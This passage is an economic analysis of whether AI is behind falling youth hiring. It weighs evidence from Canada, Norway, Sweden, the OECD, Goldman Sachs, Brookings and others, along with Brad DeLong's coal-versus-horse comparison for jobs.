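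Hiring of young people has also fallen in Canada, including in jobs with little exposure to AI, and Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Such a general fall points to a weak economy or cautious employers. AI could still be having a smaller effect in particular occupations, and Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports signs that some people find it harder to get work in the most exposed ones.

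If AI were the main reason young people are struggling in the job market, the effect should be easy to see in Norway, where 35 per cent of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest rate in Europe and more than twice the EU average. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a study that used three methods and found no evidence, beyond a slight tendency, that AI had made young workers especially vulnerable. In Sweden, researchers at Örebro University and the institute Ratio attributed most of the fall in job advertisements to the weak economy, but thought AI was partly responsible for a significant drop in young people's employment.

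According to the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), the gap in unemployment between young people and everyone else began to widen across rich countries before ChatGPT and similar models spread. Young workers often have temporary contracts and little experience, so they are usually among the first to suffer in any slowdown. A fall in their hiring can therefore be an early sign of problems other than AI.

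### What Goldman Sachs expects

In January 2026 the Goldman Sachs analysts Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs in the United States while firms adopt it. As Edwards reports, they calculated that AI could automate 25 per cent of all working hours and assumed that it would raise output per worker by 15 per cent. They then estimated the job losses from the past relationship between productivity gains and job losses. They expect this to raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points, or a million people, at its peak.

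Those two results can both be right only if most displaced workers find new jobs fairly quickly. Six or seven per cent of American jobs is about ten million, ten times the expected rise in unemployment. If firms shed these jobs evenly over ten years of AI adoption and each worker needs eleven months to find another, unemployment would be 0.6 points higher throughout. If adoption took five years, the rise would be 1.2 points, and if workers also took twice as long to find a job, it would be 2.4 points.

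Briggs and Dong therefore base their forecast on earlier technologies, both for the number of jobs lost and for the expectation that AI will create new occupations. They point out that only 40 per cent of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. Expecting new occupations is sensible if a technology leaves new tasks to people. But the comparison with horses is about what happens when machines get the new tasks too, and a forecast that assumes they won't is not evidence against the comparison.

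### Coal or a horse?

In March 2026, Annie Lowrey, a journalist at The Atlantic, suggested a test for individual workers: "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" The economist Brad DeLong discusses it in a blog post, *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*. Steam engines turned about 0.5 per cent of coal's energy into useful work around 1750, 2 per cent by 1800 and 10 per cent by 1850. An engine in 1850 therefore needed a twentieth as much coal as one in 1750 to do the same job. But cheaper power found so many new uses that coal consumption rose enormously, an effect known as Jevons's paradox. The scale effect (more uses for power) outweighed the substitution effect (less coal for each job), whereas the substitution effect was the larger one for horses when tractors replaced them.

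DeLong likens software engineering to coal, at least for the next few years. If AI lets each engineer write twice as much, the number of engineers will hold up only if customers want at least twice as much software. That is plausible, because many businesses have never been able to afford their own programs. Clerical work is more like the horse's. A company with 500 employees has to run its payroll once a month, and it won't run it more often just because doing so has become cheaper.

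Recent figures give this division mixed support. Employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since late 2022, while that of their older colleagues has been stable or has grown, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. This fits the comparison with horses, at least for newcomers. But software engineers are not obviously doing well either. *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), from the French statistics office INSEE, reports that IT employment is declining in both France and the United States. Demand for software may yet grow enough to bring jobs back, or AI may be writing much of the extra software without extra engineers.

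The test's answer can also go out of date. A carter in 1860 could truthfully have answered "coal", since every new railway station brought more goods to cart, and that answer stayed right for about fifty years, until the truck arrived. DeLong accepts that any set of tasks can become horse-like once customers have enough of the product or machines improve. The test therefore works for today's machines, but Lowrey asked whether a job would exist in five years.

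### Ordinary change or the start of a decline?

Horse prices and the number of foals fell before the final decline, but a similar fall in the mid-1890s had proved temporary. Somebody watching the market in 1924 would therefore have had trouble telling whether the fall would last. The same pattern in human pay and hiring could not settle that question either.

The mix of occupations has not been changing unusually fast so far. A review by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, compares the past three years with the periods after 1984, when computers were entering offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet was new. The mix changed at a similar pace in all three periods, and more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were leaving the farms. The review says it is premature to claim that AI is already harming particular groups of workers. It also points out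 that fewer than a fifth of American firms use AI, and that bosses have a motive to blame AI for layoffs caused by hiring too many people after the pandemic.

The American payroll figures end in June 2026, so they don't cover the period from July to November, when the best AI system's success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects more than doubled. Any effect of that progress on hiring would appear in figures that nobody has collected yet.

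In November 2022 the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI employed 57 per cent of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample. Job losses there would have cut the age group's total employment by about 6 per cent, but growth in other occupations limited the fall to 2 per cent. Employment rose in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11 per cent in some. This looks much more like workers moving between occupations, though incompletely, than like the 1920s, when horses were losing work in the cities and on the farms at once.

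If a horse-style decline were starting, it should spread to the occupations that take in the extra workers, as it spread to southern horses before the South had many tractors. Real starting pay should then fall in jobs that AI cannot yet do, such as care work and building, as more young people apply for them. Up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious difference in young people's starting pay between more and less exposed jobs, so this crowding has not shown up. Because wages move slowly, it could be under way for some time before it affected pay.
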